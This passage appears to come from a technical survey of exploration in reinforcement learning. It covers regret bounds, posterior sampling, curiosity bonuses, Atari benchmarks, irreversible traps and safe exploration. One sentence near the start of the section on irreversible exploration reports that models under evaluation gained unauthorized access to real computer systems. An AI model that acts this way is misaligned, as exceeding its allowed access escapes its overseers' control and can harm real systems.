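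A polynomial number can still be enormous. Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof sets $K$ to at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$, where $N$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. On the chain, where the best policy earns 0.05 a step, setting $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=20$ gives about $4\times10^{15}$ tries of each button, although one is enough. The number is so large because the formula has to cover every MDP of that size, including ones with very noisy transitions. The formula is useful because it shows that the amount of exploration required doesn't double with each added state.

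### UCRL2 and the cost of getting around

An R-MAX agent treats an action as completely unknown until the $K$th try and as accurately known afterward. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, which makes this change gradual, as UCB does for bandits. The agent keeps a confidence range around each estimated reward and each set of transition probabilities. It picks an MDP within these ranges that has the highest achievable average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It replans once it has doubled its number of tries of some state-action pair. As evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the optimistic MDP approaches the real one.

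With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret after $T$ steps (here $T$ is the total number of steps, not the length of a phase) is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. $D$ is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the best route, for the pair of states where this takes longest. The chain's diameter is 19. It matters because one exploratory action can land the agent in a bad part of the MDP, and getting back may take up to $D$ steps. If the agent can never get back, the diameter is infinite and the bound says nothing.

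Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$, so their bound is too high by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{DS}$, ignoring logarithms. They calculate that the guarantees for E3 and R-MAX translate into regret of order $T^{2/3}$ at best. As with R-MAX, the constants in their bound are too large for it to predict behavior on a small problem. For about the first four trillion steps on the chain with $\delta=0.05$, the bound exceeds the total reward the best policy could collect.

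### Sampling a whole world

Thompson sampling extends to MDPs if the agent samples a complete MDP from its posterior instead of a payout rate for each option. The agent does this at the start of each episode, computes the optimal policy for the sampled MDP, and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior with what it observed. Strens proposed this method in 2000, and *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) proved the first regret bound for it.

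Suppose an agent on the chain knows that exactly one button in each state moves it forward, and considers the two colors equally likely to be correct. Each MDP it samples is a guess at the whole sequence of correct buttons. The agent follows the guess until it fails, and the failure reveals the correct button in that state. On average, its first guess is wrong in half of the states, so it fails 10 times and reaches the reward in the 11th episode.

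The agent keeps the same sampled MDP throughout an episode so that it can carry out a long plan. If it drew a new one at every step, it might head for a possible reward at one end of a corridor, turn around after the next draw, and reach neither end.

The known regret rates, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows. $H$ is the length of an episode.

| Method | Regret after $T$ steps | What the guarantee covers |
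|---|---|---|
| E3 and R-MAX | $T^{2/3}$ at best | any MDP, with high probability |
| UCRL2 | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | any MDP with diameter $D$, with high probability |
| Posterior sampling, 2013 analysis | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | the average over MDPs drawn from the prior |
| Posterior sampling, 2016 analysis | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | the average over MDPs drawn from the prior |

Regret averaged over the prior can be low even if regret is high on MDPs that the prior makes rare. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that later variants of posterior sampling also achieve tight worst-case bounds.

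In early experiments, posterior sampling did far better than the bounds suggest. Osband and his co-authors tested it on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming left always succeeds and earns a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps with a reset every 20, posterior sampling had a regret of about 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2. Without resets, the figures were 106 and 3,640.

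Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, trace the difference to how UCRL2 combines its confidence ranges. UCRL2 sets a separate range for each state and action, then plans as if the true values were all at the favorable ends of their ranges. Suppose a plan depends on the sum of 25 independent estimates, each typically off by 0.1. If every error pointed the same way, the sum would be off by 2.5, but independent errors largely cancel and leave a typical error of about 0.5. UCRL2 plans for an error closer to 2.5, so it keeps exploring long after the evidence has ruled out such a favorable world. An MDP sampled from the posterior has errors in both directions, which largely cancel. Osband and Van Roy suspect that an optimistic method without this flaw would take too long to compute.

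### Planning with beliefs as part of the state

In posterior sampling, the agent plans as if the sampled world were certainly the real one, so it never plans to learn something and then act differently as a result. An agent can make such plans if it treats its own beliefs as part of the situation.

The resulting model is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its states are pairs $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $b$ is the agent's posterior over possible MDPs. An action changes both, because its result moves the agent and also updates its beliefs. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of a pair is

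$$V(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{r,s'}P_b(r,s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r+\gamma V(s',b')\bigr]$$

Here $P_b$ is the probability of reward $r$ and next state $s'$ averaged over the agent's posterior, and $b'$ is the posterior after the agent observes $r$ and $s'$. Even without an exploration bonus, the formula assigns more value to an informative action because the resulting beliefs let the agent choose better later.

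Suppose an agent stands at a machine that pays 0.8 every round. At the other end of a corridor is a machine that pays either 1 every time or nothing, with even odds. The walk takes $k$ unpaid rounds each way, and $\gamma=0.99$. On a scale where receiving 1 every round forever is worth 1, walking over, trying the machine once and returning if it fails is worth

$$\gamma^k\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\gamma^{k+1}\cdot 0.8\right)$$

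This exceeds 0.8 when the machine is up to seven steps away and is below 0.8 from eight steps on, so the agent should explore only if the machine is within seven steps. Half the time, an agent using posterior sampling would draw a world in which the machine pays. Success is certain in that world, so a walk of up to 22 steps looks worthwhile.

The solution of a Bayes-adaptive MDP balances exploration and exploitation exactly, because it maximizes expected reward over every possible sequence of actions and results, weighted by the agent's probabilities. It is therefore optimal only relative to the agent's prior. If the agent gave the distant machine a 40 per cent chance of paying instead of 50, it would stay put at seven steps and never find out whether its estimate was wrong.

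Exact solutions are rarely computable. In an ordinary MDP, a planner can merge all histories that end in the same state, because only the state affects what happens next. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, it can't merge histories that leave different evidence, because they lead to different states. With two actions and six possible next states, looking 20 steps ahead can involve $12^{20}$ histories, or about $4\times10^{21}$. Osband and Van Roy call the exact calculation intractable for anything beyond "the simplest of toy problems". The Gittins index avoids this problem for independent bandit options, but in most MDPs, actions lead to shared states, so the calculation can't be split into separate parts.

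### Randomized value functions and ensembles

In a large task, such as a video game, the agent can't store a separate transition estimate for every state or solve a sampled MDP. Many agents instead train a neural network to estimate a value function, which gives the total future reward the agent can expect after each action in each state. The network can estimate values for states the agent has never encountered, based on similar states that it has.

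*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, 2017) applies posterior sampling directly to the value function. The agent draws a random but plausible value function and acts greedily on it. As in a bandit problem, actions with little evidence sometimes get high draws, but here a high draw can also influence the agent's choices many steps earlier. A value function estimates an action's value as its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, so a high sampled value for a button in state 20 also raises the values of the buttons that lead there. "Deep exploration" is this ability to take a series of steps for the sake of what the agent might learn at the end.

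A bootstrapped ensemble is a practical way to get such samples. The agent trains several networks, each on a different random resample of its experience. At the start of each episode, it picks one network at random and acts greedily on that network's estimates until the episode ends. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so picking one at random roughly imitates a draw from a posterior.

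Resampling alone fails on the chain. Until the agent finds the reward, every recorded result is zero, so every resample contains only zeros and cannot make the networks' predictions differ. The usual remedy is to add a fixed random function, called a randomized prior, to each network's output. Training can cancel out this function where the agent has data, but elsewhere the function still gives some untried actions high values.

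Researchers often test these methods on Deep Sea, a version of the chain laid out on an $N\times N$ grid. The agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at each step, going diagonally left or right. It reaches the goal in the bottom right corner only if it goes right every time. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, so an agent that hasn't found the goal learns to go left. If an epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ has learned to prefer left at every step of a 20-step route to the goal, it goes right 5 per cent of the time at each step, and its chance of going right 20 times in a row is about $10^{-26}$.

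*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports a test on the 20-row version, in which the action that moves the agent right varies from row to row. An ensemble of 20 networks with 20 randomized priors needed about 5,200 episodes, compared with about a million expected for random play. The grid has 210 reachable squares with two actions each, so an agent that kept an exact record and headed for an untried action in every episode would find the goal within 420 episodes. The ensemble needs more because its networks learn values gradually from data, but unlike an exact record, they can also be used when there are too many states to list.

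The 2026 paper itself proposes getting the random value functions from a single network, and tests this on grids of up to 50 rows. It also confirms that resampling without a prior doesn't produce deep exploration. The ensemble's figure warrants some caution because it comes from a paper that proposes a competing method.

An agent can also combine randomness with optimism. The 2021 paper *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* describes an agent that adds random noise to the numbers it is trying to fit, repeats the fit several times and uses the highest estimate. At least one estimate is likely to be optimistic, so the agent behaves much like one with an exploration bonus. The experiments used a 10-row Deep Sea, on which even random play succeeds about once in a thousand episodes.

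A method that solves Deep Sea may still do poorly on other tasks. Yasui (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed six small tasks, each difficult for a different reason, such as noisy rewards, misleading rewards or transitions that push the agent back. Only one of the methods he compared did well on all six. Zhao (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Model-Free Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested 13 methods on versions of these tasks, and none did well on all of them. At the time, many leading agents still explored using epsilon-greedy or similarly simple rules and compensated with huge amounts of training data.

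Zhao also found that performance depended heavily on how an agent encodes its state. Almost all the methods did significantly worse with ordinary neural networks than with tile coding, which divides the range of possible states into overlapping cells. But the better encoding depended on the method, and randomized value functions were among those that did particularly poorly with tile coding.

### What a visit count takes for granted

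To count its visits to a state, an agent has to recognize the state when it returns. Brafman and Tennenholtz state this as an assumption of R-MAX, and Kearns and Singh list it as a limitation of E3. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) point out in *MDPs with Unawareness* that an R-MAX agent doesn't need a complete list of states in advance, because it can discover new ones as it goes. It does have to know every action from the start, a requirement that their variant, URMAX, removes. But the agent still needs a fixed rule for deciding whether its current situation is a new state or one it has already visited.

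If the rule is too coarse, the agent can stop exploring too early. Suppose an agent on the chain can't tell state 7 from state 12, and the correct button is red in state 7 and blue in state 12. It combines the results from both states into one record and eventually marks both buttons as known, so its counts show nothing left to explore. But no policy that always presses the same button in this combined state can reach the reward, because red fails at state 12 and blue fails at state 7.

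If the rule is too fine, the counts never build up. Suppose a warehouse robot treats every distinct camera image as a separate state. Because the light changes slightly, it almost never sees the same image twice, so even an aisle it has driven down a thousand times consists of states it has visited once. R-MAX would still assume that every action there earns the maximum reward, and the robot would have no more reason to enter a new aisle than to drive down the old one again.

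## Novelty and curiosity as reasons to act

Since exact visit counts are useless to an agent that sees through a camera, designers of such agents compute some other sign that a situation is new or instructive, and add it to the reward:

$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t+\beta\,r^{\text{int}}_t$$

Here $r^{\text{ext}}_t$ is the task reward, $r^{\text{int}}_t$ is an exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, that the agent computes from its own experience, and $\beta$ is the bonus's weight. The agent learns to value actions that lead toward a bonus, so it may cross familiar rooms to reach a new one, much as an R-MAX agent plans a route to an untried action.

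Designers have tried bonuses for the rarity of a state, for errors in the agent's predictions, for improvement in those predictions, and for information about the environment. All of these bonuses are usually high on a first visit to a new place, so they are easy to confuse.

### Four kinds of bonus

The bonus for rarity shrinks as the number of visits to a state grows, usually as $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$. To extend it to images, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. Their agent trains a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible image on the basis of those seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of image $s$, and $\rho'$ its probability after the model has trained on $s$ once more. The pseudo-count is

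$$\hat N(s)=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

The pseudo-count is the number of earlier visits at which one more visit would raise an ordinary frequency from $\rho$ to $\rho'$. Suppose a warehouse robot takes a new photograph of an old aisle, and the photograph's probability rises from 0.020 to 0.021. The pseudo-count is about 20, although the robot has never seen that exact image. For a photograph of a new aisle, the probability might rise from 0.0001 to 0.0011, which gives a pseudo-count of 0.1 and a bonus 14 times as large.

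A bonus for prediction error pays the agent when something happens that it did not expect. In its plainest form, the agent predicts the next image and receives the size of its error. The intrinsic curiosity module, from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), measures the error in learned features $\phi$ instead of pixels:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t=\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\|^2$$

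The features come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. A second network predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$, from the current features and the action. Leaves moving in the wind don't help the first network infer the action, so nothing in training pushes the features to encode them, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict them.

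Random network distillation also uses prediction error, but the agent doesn't predict the future. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train a neural network $\hat f$ to reproduce the output of another network $f$, whose weights are random and never change, on the states the agent visits. The bonus is $\|\hat f(s)-f(s)\|^2$. The output of $f$ is arbitrary, but $\hat f$ reproduces it better on states like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state.

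A learning-progress bonus rewards an agent for reducing its prediction error from one observation to the next. If the agent's error about an event is $e_n$ before a new observation and $e_{n+1}$ afterward, the bonus is $e_n-e_{n+1}$. The agent gets no bonus for events it already predicts perfectly or for events it predicts badly without improving.

Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about how the environment works:

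$$r^{\text{int}}_t=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\text{posterior after the observation}\,\|\,\text{beliefs before it}\bigr)$$

The information bonus rewards any information about the environment, whereas information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a suitable density model that averages over many hypotheses, the information gain about those hypotheses is at most $1/\hat N$. After 100 visits, the information bonus is at most 0.01, while the count bonus is still 0.1. They cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking as fast as $1/N$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too early.

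### The noisy television

The standard test for a curious agent is a maze that contains a television showing static. The static is always unpredictable but useless, so a good curiosity bonus should not keep the agent watching it.

The signals differ even for a single light that is on half the time at random. The best possible forecast is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 at every step, so a bonus for prediction error never fades. After 1,000 steps, the agent has seen the light on and off about 500 times each, and its count bonus has dropped to about 0.045. Its forecasts have stopped improving, so learning progress is close to zero. If the agent began by treating every frequency as equally likely, it gained an average of 0.19 nats of information about the light's frequency from its first observation, and gains about 0.0005 from its thousandth.

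Exact counts also fail on a full screen of static. A screen of 100 by 100 black or white pixels can show $2^{10000}$ pictures, so practically every picture is a first visit and gets the full bonus. A pseudo-count avoids this problem if the density model learns to treat all static as the same kind of image, because one more frame then hardly changes the probabilities. Information gain similarly depends on the agent's hypotheses. An agent that considers only how often each pixel is white soon has nothing left to learn, but one that allows a separate rule for what follows each picture learns something from every frame.

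The intrinsic curiosity module ignores a television that runs in the background, but not one that the agent can control with a remote. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a test in which an agent given such a remote was drawn to the noise. A change of picture reveals that the agent pressed the button, so encoding the screen helps the network that guesses the agent's actions. The next picture is still random, so the agent can produce a new surprise with each press.

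Burda and colleagues found the same failure in a video game without a television. Their games sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it could not predict whether one more step would take it across.

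Random network distillation removes this cause of error because the fixed network's output is a deterministic function of the current image. Static can still attract the agent for a time, since each frame is an unfamiliar input until the second network has learned to match the fixed network's output on static in general.

Learning progress was the first remedy proposed, in 1991, and it addresses the problem most directly. However, the agent must measure small changes in error, which Burda and colleagues say takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale. The agent also gets no reward from a subject that is learnable but too hard for it to begin learning. Finally, learning progress does not distinguish useful knowledge from trivia. If the television showed a thousand different films instead of static, an agent rewarded for progress or information could earn reward by watching all of them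 before it looked for the exit.

### *Montezuma's Revenge*

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs and jumps through rooms full of traps, collecting keys that open doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and a player may need hundreds of steps to get from one reward to the next. The game became the best-known test of exploration because agents that played most Atari games well scored close to zero on it.

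Those agents used deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network as a value function, usually with epsilon-greedy exploration. Until the agent finds a reward, its estimates give it no reason to prefer any action, and random moves usually end in a trap. Burda and colleagues note that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Early deep Q-learning agents therefore found the reward occasionally but failed to learn reliably from it. Later agents reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method.

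The scores below come from agents with different amounts of training and different prior knowledge, so differences in score don't measure the exploration method alone.

| Player | Score | Method of exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | |
| Pseudo-counts, 2016 | 6,600 in the best run | bonus for rare images |
| Next-state prediction, 2018 | 400 | bonus for prediction error |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | 8,152 | bonus for error in copying a random network |
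| Agent57, 2020 | above the human average | two novelty bonuses, with a bandit that sets their weight |
| Go-Explore, image cells | 43,791 | return to a stored state, then explore |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen features | 1,731,645 | the same, with cells based on room, position, level and keys |

An agent trained with random network distillation often found 22 of the 24 rooms. With only the novelty bonus and no reward from the game, it consistently found more than half. Burda and colleagues also counted bonuses earned after "game over", so that the agent would not avoid a risky jump just because dying would end its bonuses. But the agent rarely finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the agent must open the last two doors to finish. It therefore has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them, and its bonus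 for saving keys was too small to make up for that.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) combines two measures of novelty. One compares the current state only with earlier states from the same episode. The other is random network distillation, which fades over the whole of training. The agent limits the second measure to between 1 and 5, then multiplies the first by it. It learns 32 policies with different bonus weights and discount factors, and a bandit algorithm chooses one for each episode based on their recent scores. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed longer for *Montezuma's Revenge* and 78 billion frames for *Skiing*. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a later agent, MEME, scored 364,000 on *Asteroids* after 1 billion frames,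 compared with 105,000 for Agent57 after 90 billion. In the same paper, MEME reached only a third of Agent57's score on *Alien*.

### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) base Go-Explore on a different diagnosis. In *First return, then explore*, they argue that agents with exploration bonuses fail in two ways, which they call detachment and derailment. In detachment, the agent loses track of a promising place. For example, it may go partway into one corridor, turn into another, and then find no bonus left along the route back to the first. In derailment, the agent heads back to a promising place but takes exploratory actions on the way, and one of them kills it.

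Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, with the sequence of actions that led to each. To keep the archive small, it shrinks every frame to a coarse grey image and treats frames that become identical as one cell. It repeatedly picks a cell from the archive and returns there without exploring, usually by restoring a saved game state. From there it takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that it moves farther from where it started. Any new cell goes into the archive, and a better route to an old cell replaces the stored one.

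This search produces a sequence of actions that works only if the game responds identically every time. A second phase uses the best sequences as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with random disturbances. The scores in the table are from the trained policies.

Outside a simulator, an agent can't restore a saved state, so Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a policy to return to the chosen cell. With hand-chosen features, it scored 97,728. Their best evidence that returning matters comes from a simulated robot arm that had to place an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a count bonus and the same cells as Go-Explore never earned the task's reward in a billion frames, about 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to find successful sequences for all four shelves.

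### Results across the Atari games

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, asked how much of the progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* came from the bonuses. Earlier comparisons had mixed different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so the researchers gave every bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning, and trained it for 200 million frames.

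On *Montezuma's Revenge*, pseudo-counts and the newer random network distillation both averaged close to 5,000 points, far above epsilon-greedy, while the intrinsic curiosity module was only slightly better than epsilon-greedy. On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, these exploration bonuses gave no visible advantage, and epsilon-greedy clearly beat them on *Gravitar*. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by roughly equal amounts. Neither tuning the bonuses on easier games nor training for a billion frames on the hard ones changed this.

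They explain the results on the six hard games by suggesting that the games were no longer so hard. Researchers had put them on the list because an early deep Q-learning agent with epsilon-greedy exploration did badly on them, and Rainbow learns better from the same kind of exploration. The comparison may understate how well random network distillation works. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) mention that they used its bonus without the other techniques from the original paper, which had been critical to its final score.

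Agent57's results are consistent with this. Unlike an agent with a fixed novelty bonus, Agent57 has a bandit that can reduce the bonus in games where novelty is a distraction. Badia and colleagues also tested an agent with no novelty bonus, only a bandit that chose how far ahead to look, and it beat the human benchmark on 54 of the 57 games.

### Curiosity methods in 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes robust exploration by curious agents around noisy televisions as unsolved and proposes a way to measure learning progress that takes less computation. One network predicts the next observation. A second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The agent's bonus is this predicted error minus the first network's current error, both on a logarithmic scale. On static, the two are equal on average, so the bonus averages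 zero.

They tested this bonus on a car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of the car's possible positions and speeds, divided into 100 bins, that each agent visited.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
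| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error in action-related features (the curiosity module) | 90.9 | 12.8 |

The curiosity module's collapse is another case of the remote-control problem. Learning progress lost the least when noise was added, but without noise it explored less than two of the other methods, and its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is smaller than the spread between its own five runs. The results also come from the method's inventors. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hou and colleagues report that their agent began to score well within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

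Another test suggests that random network distillation only partly resists noise. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with this bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent that simply practised reaching a given goal. The extra time did little harm, since the television lowered the first agent's success rate by about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent.

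### Two states that look the same

Novelty bonuses reward an agent for encountering the unfamiliar. Since anything the agent hasn't discovered is unfamiliar, the bonuses should draw it toward discoveries, but only when those discoveries differ from what it has already seen in ways that its features record.

Those features don't have to include a concept of the new thing. When Burda and colleagues' agent first picked up a torch in *Montezuma's Revenge*, its bonus jumped because the torch changed the picture on the screen, although nobody had told the agent what a torch was.

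Two different states can look identical on screen. Burda and colleagues point out that the screen shows how many keys the agent holds but not which doors it has opened. Suppose the agent is in a room with one key left and has opened one door elsewhere on the level. The screen can look the same whether the agent unlocked a room it has never entered or opened a different door, leaving that room locked.

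Let $\phi(s)$ be the input to the bonus. If $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$, the bonus must be the same in both states, so an agent that has visited $s_2$ a thousand times gets no more for reaching $s_1$ than for visiting $s_2$ again. It would earn a bonus on entering the new room, but in $s_1$ it has no sign that the room is now within reach. Giving the policy a memory can help it act differently in the two states, but a bonus computed from the screen is still the same in both.

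Go-Explore's cells have the same limitation. Ecoffet and colleagues note that putting every frame in one cell would prevent exploration. The cells they chose by hand for *Montezuma's Revenge* include the keys the agent holds and, although the screen does not show this, the rooms where it found them. These cells helped raise the score from 43,791 to 1.7 million, although they also recorded the agent's position and were used with better rules for choosing which cell to return to. In each case people had decided which differences would matter. Recording the agent's entire history would avoid that choice, but then every state would be new, as every camera image was for the warehouse robot.

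## Exploration that cannot be undone

Go-Explore can send its character off a ledge in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it can restore a saved game afterward, but a warehouse robot that drives off a loading dock cannot undo the fall. A trap is a state from which no policy can recover the reward that the agent loses by entering it. The agent may still function in a trap. For example, a robot locked in a side room with a few parcels to sort is in a trap if it would have earned more reward outside.

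### One untested button

An agent has a red button that gives a reward of 0.9 every round and a blue button that nobody has pressed. In the good world, blue gives a reward of 1 every round. In the bad world, the first press of blue breaks the machine, and the agent gets no reward from then on.

Until that first press, the two worlds produce identical results, so any learner waits equally long on average in both. Let $x$ be the average share of the $T$ rounds that passes before the press, with $x=1$ if the agent never presses blue. Its expected regret per round is then at least about

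$$0.1\,x\ \text{ in the good world}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\,(1-x)\ \text{ in the bad world.}$$

Regret vanishes in the good world only if $x$ goes to 0, and in the bad world only if $x$ goes to 1, so no learner can do both. The best compromise is to press blue after 90 per cent of the rounds, which gives a regret of 0.09 a round in either world. Trying red for longer doesn't help, because its results carry no information about blue. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with two worlds that differ in which action is safe and which is ruinous. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

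R-MAX would press blue at once, because it assigns the maximum reward to unknown actions. Posterior sampling would press it by the second episode on average if the two worlds started out equally likely. An agent that plans with its beliefs as part of the state would press blue only if it gave the good world a probability above 0.9. That is the right choice given its beliefs, but there is no guarantee that it will work out well if those beliefs are wrong.

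The regret bounds for MDPs avoid the problem by assumption. UCRL2's bound requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity in this literature. Other bounds require that the agent returns to the start after each episode. Another way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, an agent with a broken machine has no further regret, since nothing it does makes a difference. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind, across general enough classes of worlds, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

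Designers can usually reset a simulator, but a reset undoes only the effects that stay inside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports incidents in which models under evaluation gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

### The argument that curiosity kills

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that an agent that is sure to learn to act optimally everywhere is also sure to come to grief. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its discounted average reward. The argument has three premises:

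1. The agent is asymptotically optimal. In every world that a computer program could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position.
2. The real world contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that brings the value close to 1 forever.
3. Destruction stays within reach. Some fixed sequence of behavior, begun in a recognizable situation that keeps recurring, destroys the agent with a probability of at least some $\varepsilon>0$.

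Cohen and colleagues derive from the first two premises that the agent must try everything. Suppose it passes a cliff every day and has never jumped. Imagine a world that matches the real one until the first jump, then gives a reward of 1 forever. Until it jumps, the agent sees the same evidence in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the imaginary world, jumping is worth 1, while an agent that keeps walking past gets less than 1 by some margin, because it has the same experiences as in the real world, where there is no heaven. If it never jumps, it falls short forever in a world that a program could simulate, which contradicts the first premise, so it must jump at some point.

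If the agent survives, it must keep jumping, because there is another imaginary world in which heaven begins only after the second jump, and another in which it begins only after the third. The proof extends this argument to longer sequences of actions one step at a time. By the third premise, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and over unlimited time it is certain to be destroyed.

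If the third premise is false, destruction is no longer within the agent's reach, and Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They also prove a version of the result for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. This version covers dangers within reach in a fixed fraction of time steps.

The easiest way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the first premise, which counts a world where heaven begins after the fortieth jump, like every other computable world, equally with one that the agent's evidence strongly supports. A Bayesian agent can give worlds like the first very low probabilities and stop exploring. In Cohen and colleagues' example, one action always gives a reward of ½, while the other gives nothing until an unknown date and 1 afterward. The agent starts with even odds that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action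 is worth trying at the start. But after a failure at step 100, the agent is 99 per cent sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent never tries again and would miss rewards that began at step 200.

To be asymptotically optimal, an agent that isn't yet trapped must leave no possibility unchecked. The standard still seems modest, because it disregards past mistakes and an agent already in a trap meets it automatically. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it is the wrong goal in a dangerous world. Their theorem is a reason not to require asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't predict that every agent that explores will destroy itself.

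The second premise fails if the agent already receives the highest possible reward. If it knew that no button could give a reward above 0.9, it would have no reason to press blue. This exception rarely helps in practice, and the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers have designed keep exploring even when they already receive the highest possible reward, so the result still applies to them.

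The third premise excludes dangers that arise only once or whose probability shrinks toward zero. It also makes "incapacitated" a broad term. A robot that fences off a cliff counts as incapacitated if the cliff was its only way to destroy itself, even though it has lost nothing it needs. Cohen and colleagues reply that a capable agent in the real world has so many ways to destroy itself that losing them all would mean losing much else. The theorem also does not specify when the fatal experiment will happen, so an agent may do decades of useful work first.

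### Staying where return is provable

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before an ordinary exploring agent had learned much. Their agent keeps the usual exploration bonuses but considers only policies that it can guarantee are safe, meaning that they preserve its ability to return. This also excludes some safe policies, so its exploration may be less than optimal. The agent needs enough prior knowledge of how its actions work to judge whether it can get back. Without any such knowledge of the blue button, it would leave the button alone, forgoing 0.1 a round if the world is good.

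SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning settings by trial, gets that knowledge from similarity. It assumes that performance cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance between settings (a Lipschitz condition). If the agent is confident that setting $a'$ performs at least at level $\ell(a')$, and $h$ is the lowest safe performance, it can certify a new setting $a$ when

$$\ell(a')-L\,|a-a'|\ge h$$

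Let $h=0$ and $L=2$, and suppose tests show a performance of at least 0.6 at setting 3.0. The agent can then certify every setting from 3.0 to 3.3. If it tests 3.3 and finds a performance of at least 0.5 there, it can go on to 3.55. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies the method to small four-rotor aircraft. The agent tests the setting whose performance is most uncertain, choosing among the certified settings that might be the best or might enlarge the certified set.

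*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that such expansion is safe for an agent that moves between states. The starting set is assumed to be safe. If the certified set is safe at one step and the agent's confidence ranges are correct, the inequality ensures that every state added to the set is also safe. The ranges are all correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, so with at least that probability the agent never visits an unsafe state.

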